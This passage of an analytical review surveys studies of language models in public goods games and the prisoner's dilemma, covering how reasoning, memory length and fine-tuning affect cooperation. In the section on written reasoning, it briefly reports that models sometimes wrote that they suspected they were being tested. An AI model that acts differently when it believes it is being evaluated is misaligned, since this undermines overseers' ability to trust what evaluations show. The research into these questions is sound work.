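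### GPT-4o with a chain of thought

Li and Shirado first tested GPT-4o in a single-round public goods game, with 100 trials per condition. When GPT-4o answered straight away, it contributed its 100 points in 96% of trials. In other conditions, it first had to write a chain of thought with a fixed number of reasoning steps. Five or six steps cut cooperation by about 60%, and longer chains did not restore it. With 15 steps, GPT-4o contributed in 33% of trials. In a separate test, they let GPT-4o answer, then told it to reflect on its response, consider the outcomes and answer again, which lowered cooperation by 57.7%.

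Reasoning must have pushed GPT-4o towards keeping the points, because its cooperation rate fell from 96% to well below 50%. More erratic answers alone could also have lowered the rate, but only to about 50%, which is what purely random answers would give.

In one trial, GPT-4o reasoned in five steps: clarify the objective, analyse the consequences of contributing, analyse those of keeping, compare the outcomes, and "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The prompt had listed the points each choice would yield, but it had not told the model to earn as many as possible for itself. GPT-4o added that goal while reasoning. If the last step had been to maximize the group's points, the same arithmetic would have favoured contributing. The fall in cooperation is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o had been miscalculating before it reasoned step by step, although we can't tell from one trial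 how often it introduced a selfish goal.

The prompt also left unclear whether the game would be played only once, describing "future interaction", the best strategies and the level of trust as uncertain. Suppose the other three players contribute until somebody stops, then never contribute again. An agent that contributes earns 200 points per round, while one that keeps its points earns 250 in the first round and 100 in each later one. Contributing earns at least as much on average if the chance of another round is at least one in three. The prompt gave GPT-4o neither that chance nor its partners' strategies, so neither choice was clearly wrong, even for an agent maximizing only its own points.

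### Four pairs of models

Li and Shirado next compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers. In the dictator game, a model divided 100 points between itself and a partner who had none. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player either kept 100 points or gave them to the partner, who received double. The table shows the average share given in the dictator game and the cooperation rate over 100 trials in each of the other games.

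| Model | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning model cooperated less in all four pairs, but by very different amounts. OpenAI's and Google's models went from almost always cooperating to mostly defecting, while Claude barely changed except in the dictator game. DeepSeek-V3 defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas without a reasoning mode, so reasoning can't be the only cause of defection.

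Claude's small change is stronger evidence about the effect of reasoning than the gap between GPT-4o and o1, because Li and Shirado tested the same Claude model with its thinking mode off and then on. GPT-4o and o1 came out months apart and differ in their training as well as their reasoning, so either could explain the gap. The earlier chain-of-thought experiment also kept the model the same, and cooperation fell substantially. Reasoning alone can therefore lower cooperation sharply in one model and hardly at all in another.

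The researchers also tested whether models would give up points to punish. In one game, a player took points from another, and the model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. Google's reasoning model punished in 81% of trials and its ordinary model in 100%, but DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more often than V3. Reasoning doesn't have a consistent effect on the willingness to enforce cooperation.

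### Ten rounds in a group

Li and Shirado then had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, in every possible mix of the two. On average, groups made up only of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points and groups made up only of o1 earned 740. Under the game's rules, these totals can only be the whole group's gain over the points its members started each round with. Full contribution in all ten rounds would gain a group 4,000 points, so the GPT-4o groups must have contributed about 98% of the time and the o1 groups about 19%.

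In the mixed groups, o1 still earned more than GPT-4o because it contributed less often. In the first round, GPT-4o contributed about 95% of the time and o1 about 20%, which gives these expected payoffs, including the points that players kept.

| Members of the group | Each GPT-4o | Each o1 | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four GPT-4o | 195 | – | 780 |
| Three GPT-4o, one o1 | 157.5 | 232.5 | 705 |
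| Two of each | 120 | 195 | 630 |
| One GPT-4o, three o1 | 82.5 | 157.5 | 555 |
| Four o1 | – | 120 | 480 |

In every mixed group, o1 leads GPT-4o by 75 points, but each o1 that replaces a GPT-4o lowers the group's total by 75 points.

If four people each choose a model to play for them, their choice is itself a public goods game, and o1 is the selfish option. Switching from GPT-4o to o1 raises a person's own score by 37.5 points, whatever the others have chosen, and lowers each of the other three scores by 37.5. If all four switch, each ends up with 120 points instead of 195.

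Equilibrium theory clearly favors o1's approach only if the game lasts a single round. The researchers did not announce in advance that the game would repeat, but after each round the players learned from the prompt that they would play again with the same group. If another round is likely enough, mutual contribution can also be an equilibrium. Groups of o1 still stayed at about 20% cooperation, which left their members worse off than members of GPT-4o groups, even by a purely selfish standard.

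The gap between the models also narrowed as they played. GPT-4o contributed less after playing with o1, and o1 contributed more when grouped with GPT-4o. In groups with two of each model, cooperation ended up below 50%. GPT-4o's cooperative default was therefore at least partly conditional on its partners contributing.

### When models can choose to allow punishment

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would set up a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a game. In each round, every agent joined one of two institutions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that institution's pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the institution's members.

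Members of the sanctioning institution could then spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. The sanction-free institution allowed neither. Each agent would have earned 52 tokens per round under full cooperation and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Model | Tokens contributed, out of 20 | Joined the sanctioning institution | Payoff per round |
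|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 39.8 |

Llama, an ordinary model from Meta, contributed 94% of its tokens. The five versions of OpenAI's reasoning models averaged 48%.

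Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models into four patterns. All four ordinary models were "increasingly cooperative". Only o1-mini was "increasingly defecting", as its agents left the sanctioning institution and their contributions fell to nothing. At low and medium effort, o3-mini showed "no change" and kept contributing about half its tokens, whatever happened. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were "unstable", switching between cooperation and defection. According to the paper's subtitle, reasoning models become free-riders, which describes o1-mini well but not the o3-mini agents that kept giving half.

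The averages also hide differences among the three versions of o3-mini, which are the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Their contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. If reasoning alone made models selfish, contributions should have fallen. The increase may not be reliable, however, because further runs cost too much and the high-effort figure comes from only one.

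Higher contributions didn't make o3-mini better off. At high effort it earned 37 tokens per round, 3 fewer than if nobody had contributed. Contributions of 12.6 tokens should have brought its payoff to about 47.5, so punishment probably destroyed around 10 tokens per agent per round. GPT-4o contributed only slightly more but used almost no punishment, and it had the highest payoff of all. The economist Özgür Gürerk and two colleagues published the original experiment, which used human participants, in 2006. Those participants contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished.

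The researchers also had GPT-4o classify the reasons agents gave for their choices. Agents in the increasingly cooperative groups used cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often than agents in the defecting groups, which more often mentioned free-riding and Nash equilibrium. o1-mini explained one choice by writing that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". The prompt had deliberately left out any goal, as in the earlier experiment with GPT-4o, so the goal of maximizing its own payoff came from the model.

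Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the rules and the wording, and Llama still cooperated while o1-mini still defected. The result is therefore less likely to depend on a particular prompt, but the two models have different developers and training. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* has the same limitation. It compares a free-riding Qwen model with a cooperative Llama model and attributes the difference to Qwen's stronger reasoning.

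### Is the developer a better predictor?

A much larger study lets us compare the effect of reasoning with that of other differences between models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Most lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the number of rounds. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed far less in games of coordination and strategic reasoning.

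The study included three comparisons of related models with and without thinking.

| Models | Cooperation without thinking | Cooperation with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

The differences for Claude and Gemini are small enough to be due to chance, and DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated more than its ordinary one. Thinking raised scores for strategic reasoning in other games for all three pairs, but it didn't make the models noticeably less cooperative. The type of game may explain much of the contrast with the 2025 results, because a model that reasons about a ten-round relationship can find selfish reasons to cooperate that don't exist in a single round.

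Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than model size, reasoning or generation does. Cooperation ranged from 39% to 72% among Anthropic's models, from 8% to 57% among Google's and from 2% to 54% among OpenAI's. The study has too few models per company to test this formally. In a calculation from its published averages, the developer accounts for just over a third of the variance among the 20 models from these three companies, which leaves most of it unexplained.

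The comparison with reasoning is also flawed because Affonso's catalogue labels only three models as thinking models. It does not give that label to GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Pro, which their developers built to reason before answering. But counting them as thinking models would not produce a clear pattern, because they cooperated 1.5%, 6.3% and 56.2% of the time, respectively.

Changes across model generations are also evidence against reasoning as the main cause. Among OpenAI's "mini" models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's "Flash" models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. Both companies were moving towards reasoning models at the time, so if reasoning were the main cause, cooperation should have fallen in both series. Neither trend holds for every model,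 however. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, up from 23.0% for GPT-5.3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 35.7%.

Cooperation rates varied partly because the models faced different opponents. The 16 mostly smaller models played each other as well as fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, but the nine larger models played only the programs, and only once in each combination. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, so its overall rate depended heavily on its partners. Its partners cooperated in 72% of the earlier rounds, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku's. With partners like Haiku's, Opus would have cooperated about 54% of the time instead of 71.5%. That calculation overstates the effect of the opponents, because a more cooperative model gets more cooperation in return.

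### What models do in the last round

The prompts stated that the game would last ten rounds, so nobody could retaliate after round ten. Affonso used this to separate models that cooperate because more rounds remain from models that still cooperate in the last round.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
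| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso calls the two Claude models terminal cooperators because they cooperated as often in the last round as in the one before. People in similar experiments typically cooperate only 10% to 20% of the time at the end. Affonso suggests that these models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not apply backward induction to such choices. The results are compatible with both explanations.

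Gemini 3 Pro is a "strategic exploiter". It cooperated while later rounds remained and always defected when none did. This is the most profitable plan against a partner who reciprocates, like contributing nine times and keeping the endowment in the tenth round of the earlier worked example. Full backward induction would have led it to defect from the start. Gemini's explanations referred to trust and reputation until round nine, then to strategy and defection. A model can therefore calculate and still cooperate often if it considers later rounds. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, made nearly the same final switch, so the switch does not require a reasoning model.

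The third type, the unconditional defector, rarely cooperates in any round. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time after its partner had cooperated, so it missed the gains available from partners who reciprocate.

### Reasoning about one round at a time

An agent can end up defecting constantly if it calculates correctly for a single round and repeats that calculation every round. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports this mistake in the written reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba. The model was playing a 30-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the prompt asked it to maximize its total score. In round three, it assumed that its partner would cooperate with some probability *p*. It calculated that cooperating would earn 3*p* and defecting would earn 4*p* + 1, so it defected.

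This is the standard argument for defecting in a one-shot game, but in a repeated game it leaves out how the partner will respond. By round 14, the model had estimated from past moves that its partner cooperated about half the time, and it defected again without accounting for how its own moves had influenced its partner's.

Jung and colleagues tested five small open models against programs based on the extortionate and generous strategies that Press and Dyson's work made possible. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model cooperated with generous programs than with extortionate ones, and how much less often it cooperated after a partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

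| Model | Type | Extra cooperation with generous programs | Drop after exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 33 | 47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 7 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | −12 | −28 |

Two of the three reasoning models adjusted to their partners far better than the ordinary models did. Llama, an ordinary model, cooperated more after a partner had exploited it. A high cooperation rate from such a model reflects little judgement about the partner, and some of the cooperation that reasoning removes may be similarly indiscriminate.

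However, distinguishing between partners didn't necessarily earn the reasoning models more points. Against the extortionate programs, their scores clustered around 1 point per round, close to the score for mutual defection. Always cooperating with the stronger of these programs would have earned them 1.91. Refusing to be exploited helps only if the partner might change its strategy in response, and these programs' strategies were fixed.

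Jung and colleagues then added a one-sentence reminder that maximizing the payoff of one round might not produce the highest total, without changing the rules or payoffs. Qwen's extra cooperation with generous programs rose from 53 to 80 percentage points, and it still stopped cooperating after being exploited. The reminder had almost no effect on Llama. At least for Qwen, much of the problem was that the model reasoned over too short a period, which the reminder partly corrected.

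In single-round games, reasoning models responded more strongly than ordinary ones to a partner's reputation, and cooperated more when they knew that future partners would see their choice. Without any reputation information, reasoning models cooperated in 60% of trials and ordinary models in 20%, the reverse of what Li and Shirado found. That comparison includes only ten trials, too few to overturn the earlier result, but it is another sign that the effect of reasoning depends on the model and the prompt.

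### Newer tests, and a task where helping is free

If reasoning lowers cooperation only because models work out that they gain by defecting, then reasoning models should help whenever they are instructed to and lose nothing by it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* with groups of ten copies of a model. To complete its tasks, each copy needed information that other copies held. Sending information was free, the sender kept its own copy, and the prompt told every agent to maximize the group's revenue.

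Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a group that played perfectly, OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%. The researchers then automated parts of the information exchange to find the cause. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could request information and finish tasks. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached 15%, compared with 99% for Gemini.

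Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, so reasoning can't explain the gap between them. Self-interest doesn't explain o3's failure either, because withholding information earned it nothing. Yadav and colleagues suggest that some models behave as if they were competing with the other agents. If so, a model might defect in a social dilemma to beat its partner, even if it interprets the payoffs correctly.

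More recent reasoning models cooperate selectively. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the choices of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 depended heavily on the partner's strategy, more than ordinary models' choices did. The partner's reputation influenced the reasoning models at first, and its strategy mattered more as the game went on. In the paper's harmony game, where cooperating is more profitable whatever the partner does, all three reasoning models cooperated every time, while ordinary models did not. Reasoning can therefore increase cooperation when a model would otherwise misread the payoffs.

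Models' reasoning can also produce arguments for cooperating. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signs of similarity between players can lead models to cooperate. The paper sorts the models' written reasoning by type of justification. One type is that players in the same position will probably reach the same decision, which gives even a self-interested agent a reason to cooperate.

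Less reasoning doesn't guarantee stable cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that removing explicit reasoning made some models' cooperation in long games vary widely from run to run. GPT-4o almost always contributed in Li and Shirado's experiment, but it often defected in the first round of some repeated games in *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation.

Researchers often explain such differences by reading what models write before they choose, but this text can be incomplete. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) tested how models' choices changed when facts about the other party changed. The full chain of thought was available for only one model, GLM 5.3, and at most a summary for the others. Some facts affected a model's behaviour even though its written reasoning didn't clearly mention them. Models also sometimes wrote that they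 suspected they were being tested. So even if GPT-4o often wrote that it should "ensure self-interest", this would not prove that the phrase caused it to defect. A better test would keep the number of reasoning steps fixed, vary whether the prompt asks the agent to maximise its own points or the group's, and measure how often the model contributes.

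## Can longer memory and more deliberation damage cooperation?

Language models can reread an exact transcript of hundreds of rounds, but many cooperate less as that record grows. In theory, a longer record should help. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2016) found that longer memories give players more ways to stabilize cooperation, especially in small groups. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) identified rules that respond to a partner's last *n* moves and can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, even if the partner remembers more. An agent with a long record can also play tit-for-tat, which uses only the previous round, and ignore the rest.

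### Eighty rounds of history

In *The Memory Curse*, Jiayuan Liu, Tianqin Li and colleagues had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds. They varied the visible history (the number of past rounds included in the prompt) from 0 to 80. They tested seven open models, all well behind today's best, and asked each to reason before choosing. They told each model that there was a 99% chance of another round and that it should maximize its long-run total. Mutual cooperation can easily be an equilibrium under those conditions, so a pair that stops cooperating does badly even if each player cares only about its own total.

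The four games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In this trust game, players earn 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, but a player can get 20 by defecting on a cooperator. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points, and both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the player with the lower claim gets 2 extra points and the other loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.

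Cooperation fell with longer history in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table shows some of these, and its last row shows a combination that was unaffected.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4% | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4% | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
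| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9% | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

The decline reduced payoffs. Gemma, a Google model, averaged 8.59 points per round in the trust game with two visible rounds and 5.19 with eighty, not much more than the 4 points for constant mutual defection.

Having no history was often just as bad for cooperation. Without a record, neither player can respond to the other's moves, so each round is in effect a one-shot game, where defection gives the higher payoff. However, the prompt still stated that the partner would see each move later. Showing just one past round raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to at least 99% for all seven models.

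Liu and colleagues describe the other ten combinations as immune, with at least 95% cooperation at every history length. That description omits the zero-history condition and a few lower results, such as Qwen's 90% in the trust game with ten visible rounds. The count of 18 is also slightly generous, because it includes Mistral-7B in the trust game, where cooperation fell only from 38% to 35% between two and eighty visible rounds. Each condition had three runs, which sometimes differed widely.

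### How a record prolongs a quarrel

In the proposed mechanism, one player defects for whatever reason and the other retaliates, as a tit-for-tat player would. Each can then cite the other's defection as a reason for caution. If only two rounds are visible, both defections soon drop out of the prompt, but if eighty are visible, they stay for eighty rounds, along with any further retaliation they provoke. Once defections fill most of the record, each player expects the other to keep defecting, and neither tries to restore cooperation.

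Gemma's written reasoning in the trust game shows this pattern. In round three, with two rounds visible, it switched to cooperation to break a run of defections. In round 256, with eighty rounds visible, it kept defecting and wrote, "No change in strategy is warranted given the opponent's unwavering behavior." Its description of the record was correct, but its partner was another copy of Gemma that was also defecting until its partner changed. Like Qwen3-8B in the 30-round prisoner's dilemma, Gemma treated its partner's behaviour as fixed.

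The formal rule called all-or-none has the same weakness. Players who follow it cooperate only if everybody made the same choice in each of the last *K* rounds. After a slip they defect together for *K* rounds, then return to cooperating. *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024) reports that a longer memory makes these strategies less efficient when players make errors. If two such players each make the wrong move 1% of the time, their choices match in about 98% of rounds. The share of rounds in which they intend to cooperate is then about 0.98 to the power *K*, which is 96% for a two-round memory, 82% for ten rounds and 20% for eighty.

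The longer memory helps them very little. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 200 points, mutual defection earns each 100, and a lone defector earns 300. Defecting therefore gains 100 points once, and each round of mutual defection that follows as punishment loses 100. With a 99% chance of another round after each one, the defector loses 99 points on average from one round of punishment and 197 from two. Remembering two rounds is therefore enough to deter a selfish partner, and remembering the other 78 only makes accidents more damaging.

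### Replacing the record

A prompt's length alone might confuse a model. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept eighty rounds in the trust game's prompt but replaced all but the most recent with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table compares the results with those from truthful records of two and eighty rounds.

| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds, then 2 real |
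|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 10% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 7% | 97% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45% | 2% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 45% |

Prompt length therefore can't explain the collapse. All five models also cooperated more with the invented record than with two real rounds alone, so a long history can support cooperation if its contents are good. With forty real rounds and forty invented ones, most of the benefit disappeared.

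A record of 78 cooperative rounds is strong evidence of a reliable partner, and a perfect reasoner who believed the record would also cooperate more. So we can't conclude from the test that the models judged the past badly.

It also doesn't show whether the models distrusted their partners or simply continued the pattern in front of them. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that failed attempts in a prompt push models towards similar errors on reasoning tasks, lowering performance by 10% to 20%. The effect remained even when models received outside feedback or successfully checked the attempts themselves. Past defections in a prompt may similarly lead to more defections. By round 500 of one public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B's "reasoning" was just a copy of the previous round's entry, and it made the same move again.

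### Training a model to look ahead

Liu and colleagues also counted words in the models' reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B used 57% fewer cooperative words, such as "trust" and "mutual", with eighty rounds visible than with two, but only slightly fewer defensive words, such as "betray" and "risk". In the unaffected combinations, forward-looking terms made up a larger share of the terms counted. But those terms included "maintain cooperation" and "continue cooperation", which a pair that is already cooperating has more occasion to write, so the word counts may reflect cooperation rather than explain it.

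The researchers therefore tried to change the reasoning directly. They collected explanations that six models had written in the public goods game, had another model score how forward-looking they were, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 of the highest-scoring ones. With eighty visible rounds, Mistral's cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in the public goods game. It also rose in three games that were not in the training data: from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game, and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma.

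The gains could come from better reasoning or from a stronger habit of cooperating. Of the forward-looking explanations, 98% ended in cooperation, though the researchers did not select explanations by the move they led to. In the published prompts, the cooperative move was labeled A0 in every game except the traveler's dilemma, where it was A3. That game is thus the best evidence that Mistral learned more than a label, though in some conditions 12% to 25% of its runs still collapsed into defection. These tests paired the tuned model with copies of itself, so an agent that cooperated regardless of its partner would also score 100%.

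### Removing the written reasoning

Next, the researchers told the models to output only a move. With eighty visible rounds, this raised cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations, by more than ten points in eight of them. It made no difference in seven of the others and lowered cooperation in the remaining four.

| Model and game, 80 visible rounds | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
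| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 6.9% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 8.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 20.6% | 25.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods game | 53.0% | 0% |

*The Memory Curse* highlights, for each model, the game in which reasoning did the most harm, so Llama's striking result may overstate the usual effect. Without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still fell from 97% to 25% as its history grew from two rounds to eighty. OpenAI built both GPT-OSS models to reason before answering, so the instruction may have removed only the explanation and not the reasoning itself. Gemma's zero wasn't an effect of memory, because without reasoning it contributed nothing at every history length except three rounds, where it contributed 79% of the time. Several other models' results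 without reasoning also jump at three rounds, to roughly their levels with reasoning, so the three-round results without reasoning may contain a mistake.

Reasoning can reduce cooperation even without a long record. In the prisoner's dilemma with no visible history, the seven models cooperated 97% of the time on average without reasoning and 43% with it. Showing them one round of history removed nearly all of this gap. Reasoning leads to defection when the round is isolated, as in the one-shot experiments, but usually not when the partner has just cooperated.

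Reasoning has the opposite effect in some tasks without a partner. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models working through a long task make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not, even when every earlier answer in the prompt was wrong. An earlier wrong answer is no reason to get the next step wrong, so a model that works out the step afresh can ignore it. A partner's past defection, however, is evidence about its next move, so a model that thinks carefully has good reason to take it into account.

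### How many rounds should people remember?

In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) controlled what people could remember about their partners. They put 368 students into groups of eight to play a prisoner's dilemma for 150 rounds, with partners randomly assigned within the group each round. Students couldn't see who their partner was, and the screen showed only the last zero to four rounds they had played with that partner.

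Cooperation fell to about 10% with no record of past rounds. It was highest, at about 60%, with two remembered rounds. That rate was significantly higher than with zero or four rounds, but not significantly higher than with one or three.

The researchers found two opposing effects. A longer clean record made students less likely to betray a cooperative partner. But defections in the record reduced cooperation by more than cooperative moves increased it, and after a run of mutual defection, students who remembered two or more rounds were less likely to try cooperating again than those who remembered one. Ma and colleagues combined the two effects in a formula for a record of *L* rounds:

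chance of cooperating = (partner's cooperation rate)^(0.097 × *L*) × (1 − 0.30^*L*)

If the partner has always cooperated, the formula gives a 91% chance of cooperation with two remembered rounds and 99% with four. If the partner defected half the time, the chance is 80% with two and 76% with four. More memory therefore helps sustain cooperation with a reliable partner but makes it harder to restore after defections. The researchers chose the formula's two constants to match average cooperation in four conditions, so its good fit is only modest support for it.

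Liu and colleagues cite this study as a human parallel, and the pattern is similar: cooperation was low with no memory and peaked with a short one. But the scale is very different, since students with four remembered rounds, the longest record in the experiment, still ended up cooperating more than half the time.

The best memory length also depends on what else an agent can see. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026), 100 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a two-dimensional plane, where they could move around. Cooperation was highest with no memory, at 90%, and fell to 26% with one remembered round and 8% with three. But even agents without memory saw whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, so they had roughly the information that one visible round provides in the other studies.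 The agents also had varied personalities. Without these, cooperation fell less steeply, from 96% to 51%, which suggests that memory reduces cooperation more when some agents are inclined to defect.

### Forgetting as forgiveness

A player that can't see an old defection can't punish it, so a short memory works like a policy of forgiving. Liu and colleagues paired players that saw two past rounds with players that saw eighty. In the trust game, the player with the short memory cooperated more in all five models tested. With Llama-4-Scout, it cooperated in 32% of rounds and its partner in 4%, so it was exploited far more often than it exploited its partner.

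In the public goods game, one short-memory GPT-OSS-20B player with two long-memory partners contributed 38% of the time, while the partners contributed 5%. But long-memory players don't always reduce cooperation. Llama-4-Scout players cooperated more in mixed groups, about 90% of the time, than in groups where everyone had the same memory length.

Forgetting also doesn't help against a partner who really is hostile. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues had four models play 20 rounds against a program that always defected, and removed the program's defections from the record late in the game. Cooperation fell from 27% to 22%, and by about the same amount when they removed nothing. They conclude that the models had settled into a pattern of retaliation that continued even after the evidence of defection was removed. But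 the program was still defecting, so cooperating would only have lost the models points, and the experiment could not test whether forgetting restores cooperation when both sides would benefit from it.

Partners may also exploit forgetfulness deliberately. *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare*, a study of how people remember their partners, notes that an error-prone memory would encourage cheating. A record of the last two rounds can deter a partner who has to return to the same player, but not one who can wait two rounds and then gain by cheating again. Whether the partner gains by waiting depends on how the player punishes cheating it still remembers.

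### Is less really more?

The bias-variance argument doesn't explain these results, because it is a reason to ignore short records. Eighty rounds give a better estimate of a steady partner's behaviour than two do. If the partner changes, old rounds become less relevant, but Parpart and colleagues would reply that a good reasoner should give them less weight rather than delete them, and that deleting them only compensates for poor judgement.

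The ten unaffected combinations partly support that view. Qwen's cooperation in the trust game dipped to 90% with ten visible rounds and was back at 98% with eighty, so it apparently kept cooperating despite seeing some defections. But several of the other combinations cooperated in every round once they had any history. Their eighty-round records contained no defections, so they are little evidence of whether a model can discount a bad record. This ability also doesn't carry over reliably between games, since Qwen's cooperation was 8% in the traveler's dilemma. The models also differ in training, and the comparison can't identify which stage of it makes a model susceptible.

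The result for fine-tuned Mistral is also ambiguous. It cooperated when it could see eighty rounds of history, so a long record doesn't make cooperation impossible. It may have learned to weigh the future against the past, which would mean better reasoning solved the problem, or it may have learned to ignore the record, as a heuristic would. Pairing it with a persistent defector would distinguish the two, since only a model that still uses the record would stop cooperating.

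Less memory could help even perfect reasoners. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) explains that a player in a game can be better off with less information, because the other players respond to what it knows. An agent deciding alone, by contrast, can't be harmed by information it is free to ignore.

Suppose two players in the 300, 200, 100, 0 prisoner's dilemma are stuck in mutual defection, and one wants to restore cooperation. The other will cooperate only when every visible round shows a cooperative move by its partner. The first player loses 100 points per round while it cooperates alone, and gains 100 per round once cooperation returns. With a two-round record and a 99% chance of another round, it loses about 200 points on average and gains about 9,800. With an eighty-round record, it loses about 5,500 and gains about 4,500, so a player who calculates correctly won't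 try. The other player could promise to overlook the old rounds, but the first would have to believe the promise. No promise is needed if the first player knows that the record holds only two rounds.

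## Does reinforcement learning on checkable tasks weaken cooperation?

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may explain why some reasoning models cooperate less, because it gives them a lot of practice at finding the one best answer. Researchers can test this by giving the same games to successive checkpoints of one model, since comparisons of finished models can't settle it.

### How the training works

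A common algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced along with a mathematics model of the same name. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one question. DeepSeek, the company that built the model, sampled 64.
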